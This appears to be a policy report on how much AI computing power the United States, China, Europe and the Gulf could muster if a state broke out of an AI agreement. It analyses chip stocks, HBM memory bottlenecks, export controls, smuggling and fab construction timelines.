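The 40% is realistic for experienced teams on Nvidia hardware and may be optimistic for Huawei's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. On chips that support 8-bit operations, using them for part of the training would raise the totals by at most a factor of two.

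Horinger also has less than 2% of the chips in China. If China could use all 2.4 million H100e in its large domestic clusters this well, they would complete about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, twice as much as Colossus 2. Combining them in one training run would be very hard because they are spread across many sites and include many kinds of chip. China could still use them to run separate experiments or train several models at once.

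### How many chips could a state redirect?

Most accelerators are already busy with commercial work, so a state can't use its whole stock on the first day. The best evidence on what it could redirect is American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% confidence interval |
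|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five frontier developers used about 6.1 million H100e, equal to 44% of the chips in the United States, though some of what they used was abroad. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and half for serving customers. If the other four did the same, around 3 million H100e, equal to about 22% of the US stock, were already being used for research and training. The US government could redirect these within days or weeks, since the staff, software and networks are in place.

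Suspending the developers' own products would free roughly as much again, but it would cut off a very large number of users, including around a billion at OpenAI alone. Some of the chips that serve customers are also in clusters without the fast networks that training needs. The remaining 56% or so runs other work, such as search features, advertising and cloud services for thousands of companies. A government would probably need emergency powers to take it and months to move the existing work elsewhere.

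It is therefore reasonable to assume that the United States could use 20–25% of its computing power for frontier research in the first month and perhaps 40–50% by the sixth, if the government is willing to compel companies. There is no comparable breakdown for China. Its government might well be able to redirect a larger share, but this alone wouldn't close the gap with the United States. If China redirected every large cluster on its territory (2.4 million H100e) and the United States used only the 22% already doing frontier research, the United States would still have about 7 million H100e at work in November 2026, three times as many.

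### Do installed chips decide the first year?

The usual claim is that existing stocks matter most over short horizons, which the formula for accumulated computation can test. If a state's stock of chips doubles every nine months, as it would at the recent worldwide rate, the chips present on the first day do 79% of the computation in the first six months and 61% over the full year, and an embargo raises both figures.

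Even a very large purchase can add less computing in its first year than the chips a state already holds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these sales would have more than doubled China's stock from the start of the year. If the chips had arrived evenly through the year and started work at once, they would have provided 1.5 million H100e-years by the end of December, compared with 1.9 million from the older chips.

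However, the claim fails for a state with a small stock when trade is open. A single new data centre in the Gulf could match everything the region already runs, so purchases could become the limiting input there within the year.

Nearly finished buildings and chips waiting in warehouses can add a lot to a state's installed compute within six months. Horinger went from 19,000 H100e in early May 2026 to 81,000 by 18 August because two more buildings had come into operation. Workers had begun clearing the land in 2023. For a state with many delivered but idle chips, faster installation could help more than any order it placed after deciding to break out.

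### A head start in capability

A state may also start with a capable model. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can continue the training without repeating the earlier computation. If the weights account for a fraction *w* of the computation that the forbidden system needs, only 1 − *w* remains. This has the same effect as multiplying the state's chips by 1/(1 − *w*).

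Suppose the forbidden system needs 10²⁷ FLOP. Horinger would take about a year to train it from scratch. If its operators already had a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and could usefully train it further, they would need 36 days. This tenfold advantage is larger than the American lead over China in chips.

Some evidence suggests that starting capability matters this much. Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only about seven months, according to an Epoch AI comparison cited in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a Bank of Finland publication. This is a shorter delay than the gap in computing power would suggest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays an explanation from the Institute for Progress. A 16-fold American advantage in training computation would imply a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover about half of this through distillation, which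 means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If equal periods of progress correspond to equal multiples of computation, half the lead is worth a factor of four, so distillation would have helped Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their training computation. The exact numbers deserve caution because Heffernan's article is a second-hand account.

Differences between American companies also suggest that knowledge and research choices can outweigh a moderate difference in chips for a while. Heffernan's article names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the leading American model in a March 2026 ranking based on users' preferences, although Anthropic ended 2025 with about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power.

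Europe and the Gulf can partly share this head start, because anyone can download open-weight models. BOFIT notes that four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese. A European government with two million H100e could start from one of these instead of training its own.

There is also substantial evidence against this. Catching up through distillation depends on access to the leader's models, and an American company could close a Chinese customer's account as soon as a breakout became known. The measured capability gap also depends on the test. The best Chinese model trailed by only 2.7% in the March ranking, but a joint US and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in July, was far behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. According to ChinaTalk, running a copied or stolen model at scale still takes many chips. The United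 States is ahead in both chips and models, so its current lead can't show which matters more.

The value of a head start depends mainly on how far the state's best model is from the system it wants to build. If the new system needs twice the total computation of the existing one, holding the weights at most doubles the state's effective chip stock. If it needs ten times as much, the weights save only a tenth of the work, and the state with more chips will almost certainly finish first. Starting capability can matter more than chips when the forbidden system is only slightly beyond what the state already has, which could easily be the case under an agreement that stopped everyone just short of the limit.

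## What limits a state over one to three years?

From the second year onwards, chips made after the decision to break out can supply a substantial share of the state's computing power. New chip factories usually take too long to build and bring into service, so almost all of these chips have to come from existing production lines. The scarcest component limits how many chips those lines can make.

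### From wafer to working chip

One factory makes an accelerator's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, on silicon wafers. Another makes DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and stacks the DRAM dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. After testing, other companies build the chips into servers and install them.

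The table gives typical times for each step, which vary between products.

| Step | Main source of leading supply | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Taiwan | About three months |
| HBM | South Korea | Three to four months, alongside the logic |
| Packaging and testing | Taiwan | One to two months |
| Servers and installation | Many countries | A few weeks to three months |

Epoch AI's report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. Installation adds more time, so extra wafers started on the first day of a breakout become working accelerators after roughly six to eight months. Until then, new chips come from wafers that were already in production, whatever the government does.

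The number of finished accelerators is

N = y × min(L/l, M/m, P),

where L is the number of good logic dies, l the number each accelerator needs, M the usable memory, m the memory each accelerator needs, P the number of accelerators the packaging plants can handle, and y the share that survives packaging. When memory is the smallest of the three terms, more logic dies add nothing.

A manufacturer can still get more out of its existing production lines. It can switch wafers from phone memory to HBM, for example, or put less memory on each accelerator. It can also improve its yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If a die of area A₀ has a yield of Y₀, a die of area A has a yield of Y₀^(A/A₀). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm²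 dies would work.

The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its newer Ascend 950, which is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller. They are made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has a yield of 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

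### Huawei's chips in 2026

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Based on their specifications, the 2026 chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e), while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Huawei's computing power reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

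The estimate adds up the number of chips that each source of memory can support. The last column below multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, which is about 0.5 H100e for an Ascend 950 and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
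| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only about a seventh of Huawei's output, while foreign HBM supports three times as much. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using a cheaper kind of memory, but that memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which takes a lot of calculation per byte of data, and the chip is much less suited to generating text.

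The foreign stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. At 16 gigabytes per stack, Huawei's share comes to 166 million gigabytes. Huawei then made 300,000 older 910B chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. If 20% of the memory was lost in packaging, these chips used 122 million gigabytes, which leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory saved another 150,000 chips' worth of the stockpile in 2025, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table. On this estimate, the stockpile runs out in 2026.

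### Chinese memory through 2028

Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output depends on HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI's model starts with SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. The model assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies it all to Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls over time because other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also want it.

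| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Wafers started in time for the year's chips | 100,000 | 385,000 | 725,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Huawei's output on Chinese HBM (million H100e) | 0.12 | About 0.5 | Just under 1 |

The wafer totals in the second row assume a straight-line increase between year ends and a five-month delay, and the 2027 output is an interpolation based on them. Timing matters a lot when production expands this fast. If CXMT had started 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026 and each had become chips immediately, it would have supplied 360,000 wafers' worth, nearly four times as much.

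Low yield also wastes much of the memory. In 2026, Huawei gets fewer than three finished accelerators per HBM wafer. Only a fifth of the HBM3 that CXMT produces is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Raising that share to two fifths would double the usable supply without new machines. Epoch AI's forecast already includes better yields by 2028, so yields would have to improve faster than forecast to raise Huawei's output above it.

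The model assumes that memory limits production throughout. If logic or packaging ran short first, its figures would be upper limits. A rough check on logic supports the assumption for 2026. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², of which 37 work at a 26% yield. At two dies each, the roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950s need about 5,000 wafers a month, a modest amount for a large manufacturer. Improving memory production would therefore help Huawei much more than making extra processors.

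Nvidia's output could reach nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, about a hundred times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. The ratio in 2026 is nearly 200 to one, mostly because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM. Its chips also provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks to 11 times, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times. More memory would still raise Huawei's output in 2028, but its weaker chips would by then account for almost half the gap on a logarithmic scale, up from about a fifth. Huawei's chips are weaker because US export controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can't print transistors as densely as TSMC.

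Nvidia's forecast growth, from 23 million to nearly 100 million H100e in two years, is slower than the recent worldwide rate. It implies doubling about every eleven months, compared with every nine months since 2024 in Epoch AI's sales data. Memory supply may therefore already be slowing growth for Nvidia, the market leader.

### How much smuggled memory could add

Smuggling HBM could be more useful to Huawei than smuggling finished accelerators, because it would remove the tightest limit on China's own chip production. Epoch AI estimated how much HBM is currently being smuggled from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly take part in the trade. It assumed that their unusually high revenue came from HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, since the extra revenue could have other causes.

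For 2028, the report considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers supply to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and there would be over 200 times as much of it as the 2026 estimate requires for its 80,000 chips with smuggled memory. The report calls smuggling on this scale implausible.

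Logic could also become the limit in this case. The Ascend chips planned for 2027 use the same manufacturing process as the 950, so an H100e would still take about four 400 mm² dies. Making eleven million H100e would take close to 100,000 wafers a month at a 26% yield. Hindustan Times describes SMIC's capacity as limited and slow to expand, so it is doubtful that SMIC could supply enough even with better yields.

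A smaller flow of foreign HBM is more plausible. For about $4 billion, Huawei could buy as much HBM abroad as it gets domestically, doubling its 2028 output to roughly 2 million H100e. That purchase would be similar in value to the $3 billion of chips that may have reached China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Huawei's output would still be about 2% of Nvidia's.

### Estimates more favourable to Huawei

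UBS, a Swiss bank, expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. This is a share of the Chinese market, so it would rise if foreign suppliers left, even without any growth in Chinese production. UBS's forecast and the forecast of Huawei making 1% as much computing power as Nvidia can therefore both be right, and UBS's market-share figure is a poor guide to how much computing power China will have.

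The forecast of just under 1 million H100e has more important omissions, because it covers only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM. If the other Chinese designers used their share of the memory as well as Huawei, the national total would be about 1.5 million in 2028. Chips with slower memory would add almost 0.4 million a year if Huawei kept making them at the 2026 rate, though its published plans through 2029 don't include any. With both additions, China could make nearly 1.9 million H100e in 2028, which is a better estimate of its output under an embargo than the forecast for Huawei alone, but still less than 2% of Nvidia's output.

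Huawei also looks stronger when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. On that basis, Epoch AI expects it to ship the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's total. Bandwidth matters when a model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Some later stages of training involve generating huge numbers of answers, so bandwidth matters for training as well as for serving customers.

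Larger networks could help too. Huawei plans to join 8,192 chips in one high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72. Data travelling between distant chips in Huawei's system must pass through shared links that may become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how serious this is. The software may also improve quickly if more Chinese developers have to use it. These gains could narrow the difference in useful performance, but they seem unlikely to make up for a hundredfold difference in output.

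### How long would China depend on its installed chips?

If a state starts with S chips and adds new ones at a rate of a per year, the new chips match the old ones in capacity after S/a years and in completed computation after 2S/a years. The table applies these formulas to China's stock, which was 4.5 million H100e by November 2026 if China has kept its 10% share of world supply. Each row assumes a constant rate of production from the first day.

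| Huawei's supply of memory | Output (million H100e a year) | New chips match old in capacity | New chips match old in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only, 2026 rate | 0.12 | 38 years | 75 years |
| All Chinese memory, 2026 rate | 0.5 | 9 years | 18 years |
| Chinese and foreign memory, 2026 rate | 0.88 | 5 years | 10 years |
| Chinese HBM only, 2028 rate | 1 | 4.5 years | 9 years |
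| Tenfold smuggling of HBM, 2028 | 11 | 5 months | 10 months |

The 4.5 million figure may be too high. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, Chinese companies, including Huawei, will make about 1.1 million in 2026, and legal imports add perhaps 0.1 million. That totals 3.1 million. To reach 4.5 million, smugglers would have to bring in another 1.4 million in 2026, more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate for all earlier years. A stock of 3.1 million would shorten every period in the table by about a third.

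Constant production is also unrealistic, because CXMT is expanding. Suppose an embargo begins at the start of 2027 and Huawei makes 0.5 million H100e that year, 1 million in 2028 and 1 million in 2029, all with Chinese HBM. The 4.5 million H100e already installed would still do 88% of the computation over two years and 81% over three. Including the other Chinese designers and the chips with slower memory lowers these shares to 78% and 68%. If Huawei also kept getting foreign memory at the 2026 rate, the three-year share would fall to 63%. Even if China had only 3.1 million H100e installed at the start, they would do 59% of the computation over three years, counting all the Chinese designers and the slower-memory chips but no foreign memory.

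Production therefore doesn't become China's limiting input within three years of an embargo, at least on these forecasts. An extra 1% of installed chips would add 135,000 H100e-years over the period, while an extra 1% of production would add at most 63,000. Production becomes the limiting input much sooner for the United States under open trade. Its stock of about 33 million H100e is only about one and a half times what it was adding per year in 2026. New chips would therefore match the old in completed computation after three years if production stayed constant, or after about 16 months if the stock kept doubling every nine months. A state with slow production depends on its original stock for longer, so it has more to gain from hoarding chips before it breaks out.

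### Legal chip sales to China

Buying foreign accelerators could shorten the time China depends on its installed chips, but legal sales had almost stopped by the end of November 2026. The United States still bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip equivalent to one H100e. But Nvidia needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship it, and the department decides case by case, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

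The department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These numbers come from a congressional committee and appear in *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on Reuters. If all the approved chips were H200s and had reached China, they would have equalled Huawei's output for 2026.

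Far fewer arrived, partly because China also restricted them. Its government wants companies to buy Chinese chips and issued its own import licences case by case. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips and that most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter reported in November, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 chips at $20,000 to $30,000 each.

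On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Sales could resume because the licensing system still exists, but several bills in Congress would tighten the controls.

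The US rule of 16 November that restricted computing rented abroad also tightened controls on foreign chip factories and packaging companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Huawei got around earlier controls in 2024 by obtaining about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

For a breakout, China's own restrictions matter less than American ones, because its government could lift them in a day. Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s may be held in Hong Kong. If so, they are on Chinese territory and should count towards China's initial stock. An analyst quoted by Global Times thought that existing Nvidia chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to twelve months, but that the companies would face more serious difficulties when they needed larger clusters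 to train new models.

### What could the United States make at home?

According to Lawfare, American companies design most of the world's accelerators but rely on Taiwan to make nearly all of them. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market overview, puts South Korean companies' share of the HBM market at about 88%. The third large HBM manufacturer, Micron, is American but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

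While trade stays open, this dependence limits how quickly the United States can add chips. CNAS (2026) reports that technology executives consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the main constraint on growth, and quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying the bottleneck is his company's wafer supply rather than electricity. Manufacturers are reluctant to expand aggressively. If the US government broke out, it could outbid other buyers or pressure suppliers to serve it first, but this would mostly divert chips from other countries.

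An embargo by Taiwan and South Korea would be far more damaging. TSMC already makes advanced logic chips in Arizona, but even US-made chips go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. A wafer holds about 60 B200-sized dies, enough for 30 Nvidia B200s, or about 65 H100e, if every die works. If an American plant devoted 10,000 wafers a month to these dies and half of them worked, it could supply the logic for about 4 million H100e a year, more than four times Huawei's output in 2026. But without advanced packaging and HBM, the dies could not be made into working accelerators.

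The United States could look for substitutes. Intel has packaging plants in the country, and engineers could redesign accelerators to use slower memory, as Huawei did. But moving a design to another manufacturer usually takes a year or more because each has its own technical rules. It seems reasonable, then, to assume almost no new leading accelerators in the first year of an embargo, apart from those already in warehouses, and perhaps a few million H100e in total over the next two years. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the country will make only about 10% of the world's semiconductors in 2030, even with the plants now under construction.

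In a blockade or war around Taiwan, South Korea could keep supplying memory unless the conflict spread, so packaging and logic would become the tightest limits. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and companies worked through such a disruption and generally found no good short-term responses. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

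China would suffer as well. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a separation of the US and Chinese economies. The estimate covers whole economies, including factories that put imported chips into phones and cars, so it doesn't measure how many accelerators each country would lose.

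A Taiwan shock would probably have the opposite effect on accelerators alone. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former US official Chris McGuire describes two separate production systems, with American designs made largely in Taiwan and Chinese AI chips made in China. A Taiwan crisis would stop most new American chips from being supplied, but SMIC and CXMT could keep working if the crisis didn't damage their plants or cut off the foreign equipment and materials they use.

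Even so, the United States has enough chips to go several years without new ones. Its 33 million H100e would provide 66 million H100e-years of compute over two years, while China's stock and all the domestic production assumed above would provide about 11.5 million. Losing Taiwan would stop most of the growth in the US stock, but China would still need more than three years to take the lead with its existing production lines.

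### Europe and the Gulf

Neither Europe nor the Gulf could make a significant number of leading accelerators within three years. Europe's strength is in chipmaking equipment, while Taiwan leads in advanced manufacturing, according to IAI, an Italian research institute. ASML's machines give European governments considerable influence over plants elsewhere. Intel uses these machines in Ireland to make advanced logic chips, but they are mainly its own processors, and Europe has no factory making the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that accelerators need. The Gulf states make neither advanced logic chips nor HBM and import every accelerator they install. An embargo would leave both regions with the chips they already had, so they would have to buy any more they needed before a breakout became known.

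## How soon could new fabrication plants add chips?

A state that expects its breakout to last more than three years could build new chip plants as well as run its existing ones harder. A new plant adds no chips until workers have built it, equipped it and learned to make good chips in it, and the time this takes varies a lot between countries.

### From permits to production

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 chip plants, divides the schedule into permits and design, then construction until the plant can start processing wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports Exyte's figures by region. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) measures the time from the start of construction to the start of production, using records of 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020.

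| Region | Permits and design before construction (Exyte) | Construction until wafers can start (Exyte) | Construction start to production (VerWey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| China | No figure | No figure | 22 months |

VerWey's European figure covers all three decades and includes the Middle East, while the others cover 2010 to 2020. Adding the first and last columns gives about 44 months for the United States, 33 for Europe and 27 for Taiwan. China would need about 28 months if we guess that its permits take as long as Taiwan's.

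These averages include many plants that make much simpler chips than accelerators. China's speed may also be hard to repeat in a breakout, because foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the large advanced plants there.

In an emergency, a government could waive permits and pay builders to work around the clock, as they already do in Taiwan. But its builders would still lack the experience of Taiwanese builders. An Exyte executive told Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese contractors can work from drawings with half the usual detail because they build such plants every day.

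A large plant also holds about 2,000 machines, called tools, with an average of 50 pipes and cables each. After connecting them, engineers run test wafers and adjust every step until the chips work reliably, a stage called qualification. They then spend months or years raising the yield.

### TSMC's first Arizona plant

TSMC's first plant in Phoenix took more than four and a half years, even with an experienced operator, government support and unrestricted access to foreign tools.

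| Step | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | 0 |
| Construction begins | Spring 2021 | 11 |
| First tools arrive | December 2022 | 31 |
| First engineering wafers | April 2024 | 47 |
| Volume production | Early 2025 | About 56 |

TSMC's Arizona plant took 20 months of construction before the first tools arrived, then about 25 months to equip and qualify. When the tools arrived, TSMC (2022) still expected production to begin in 2024. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) attributes the delay largely to a shortage of staff who could install advanced equipment.

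TSMC seems to have learned from this. Tools were due to enter its second Arizona plant in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for volume production, so going from tool installation to volume production should take less than a year. But the building took much longer. Construction had already begun in December 2022, so the whole project will have lasted nearly five years.

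TSMC expects to move far faster in Taiwan. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that the company announced another plant in Tainan in October 2026. The plant should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement, though TSMC may have started preparing the site earlier.

The Arizona plant's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable plants in Taiwan, but high yields were easier to reach there than they would be with a new process or larger chips. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) notes that TSMC had already run the same process in Taiwan for more than two years. Most of the early Arizona chips were also only about 100 mm², while Nvidia's largest are close to 800 mm². If defects are spread evenly, a plant with a 90% yield on 100 mm² chips would have only a 43% yield on 800 mm² chips. A state developing its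 own process would have to solve problems that TSMC had solved before it began production in Arizona.

### Why tools can take longer than buildings

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres, which can't print such fine patterns in one step.

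A government can shorten construction by hiring more builders, but it can't do much to speed up ASML's production of EUV machines. ASML makes only dozens a year, and each one fills 40 freight containers and uses optics from the German company Zeiss. TSMC, which has nearly 25 plants and packaging sites under way worldwide, works with toolmakers years ahead to secure what it needs. A state that ordered machines on the day of its breakout would have to wait behind such customers or outbid them.

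Developing a substitute takes far longer than waiting for delivery. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the first phase of EUV research to 1981. ASML introduced light sources powerful enough for commercial production only in 2018 and 2019. A follower should be faster, since it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it before, but it still has to master the same components.

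### China's EUV programme

US and allied export controls stop ASML from selling EUV machines to Chinese plants, so China is trying to make its own. In December 2025, Reuters, as quoted by *Weekly*, reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and was being tested. People close to the project considered 2030 a realistic target, according to a copy of the Reuters article on SemiWiki.

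Public evidence from 2026 suggests that this date is ambitious. In October, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source that it claims produces more than 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* compares this with the 250-watt class that ASML introduced in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao appears to measure power where the light is produced, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected the light. Langdao's claimed output is similar to that of Western and Japanese sources from around 2010, which were most of a decade away from commercial production.

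The company would need another three to five years to commercialise its source, which means 2029 to 2031. The separate Shenzhen project may have a better source that it has not shown publicly. But a complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer, and all of it must run reliably for months.

Chinese timetables have slipped before. In *China-developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025*, Clarke repeated an unsourced claim that full-scale manufacturing would begin in 2026. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines, but gave no date and said that Chinese chipmakers still used DUV. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. It seems safest to leave them out of any five-year estimate and to give them a moderate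 chance of mattering over ten years.

### How far SMIC can go with older machines

China has made more progress with DUV. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that manufacturers have begun producing domestic immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Li expects limited commercial use at first. DIGITIMES (2026) reports in *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* that in November 2026 the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE claimed more than 90% of the key components in its lithography systems were Chinese.

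Even a small share of foreign parts can limit the supply of chipmaking machines. The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* describes a flagship Chinese machine, backed by Huawei, that uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If China can't make suitable lenses itself, a strict embargo would make even a 90% Chinese machine as unavailable as a fully foreign one.

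DUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing or etching the same layer several times. Huawei has filed patents for a version with four rounds, called self-aligned quadruple patterning, but Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) says it is unclear whether this can produce cutting-edge chips. Every extra round takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect, so a plant needs more tools for the same output.

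SMIC's best mass-production process puts 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase its transistor density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking layers of logic. NL Times' *Huawei to develop own chip tech, reducing dependence on ASML* (2026) reports that Huawei expects 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, three years after TSMC. The 1.4-nanometre figure refers to the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Each transistor would still be 5- to 7-nanometre, so the chip would use more power than a true 1.4-nanometre chip.

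Die stacking won't reach Huawei's accelerators until 2030, and it makes high yields harder to achieve. If 35% of Ascend dies work and Huawei bonds them in pairs without testing them first, only 12% of the pairs will work. Testing each die before bonding would avoid most of this loss, but it wouldn't prevent failures in the bonding itself.

### Epoch AI's scenario for 2030

China is already building more plants. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei had three under construction, whose combined output would exceed what SMIC was then producing on comparable lines. SMIC planned to double its own 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. These plans depended on China getting enough foreign tools and improving its yields quickly.

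Memory plants are expanding too. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese manufacturers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devote 30% of them, or 600,000 a month, to HBM. That would be 18 times the rate of HBM production expected at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, about three or four times China's total computing power in November 2026. That output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

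The scenario requires memory production to grow faster as it gets larger. In the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, Chinese HBM capacity grows about 1.8-fold a year, to roughly 110,000 wafers a month. Reaching 600,000 wafers a month two years later would require it to grow 2.3-fold a year.

The table compares this with less optimistic assumptions. It scales Huawei's output in proportion to the number of HBM wafers and keeps Epoch AI's other assumptions.

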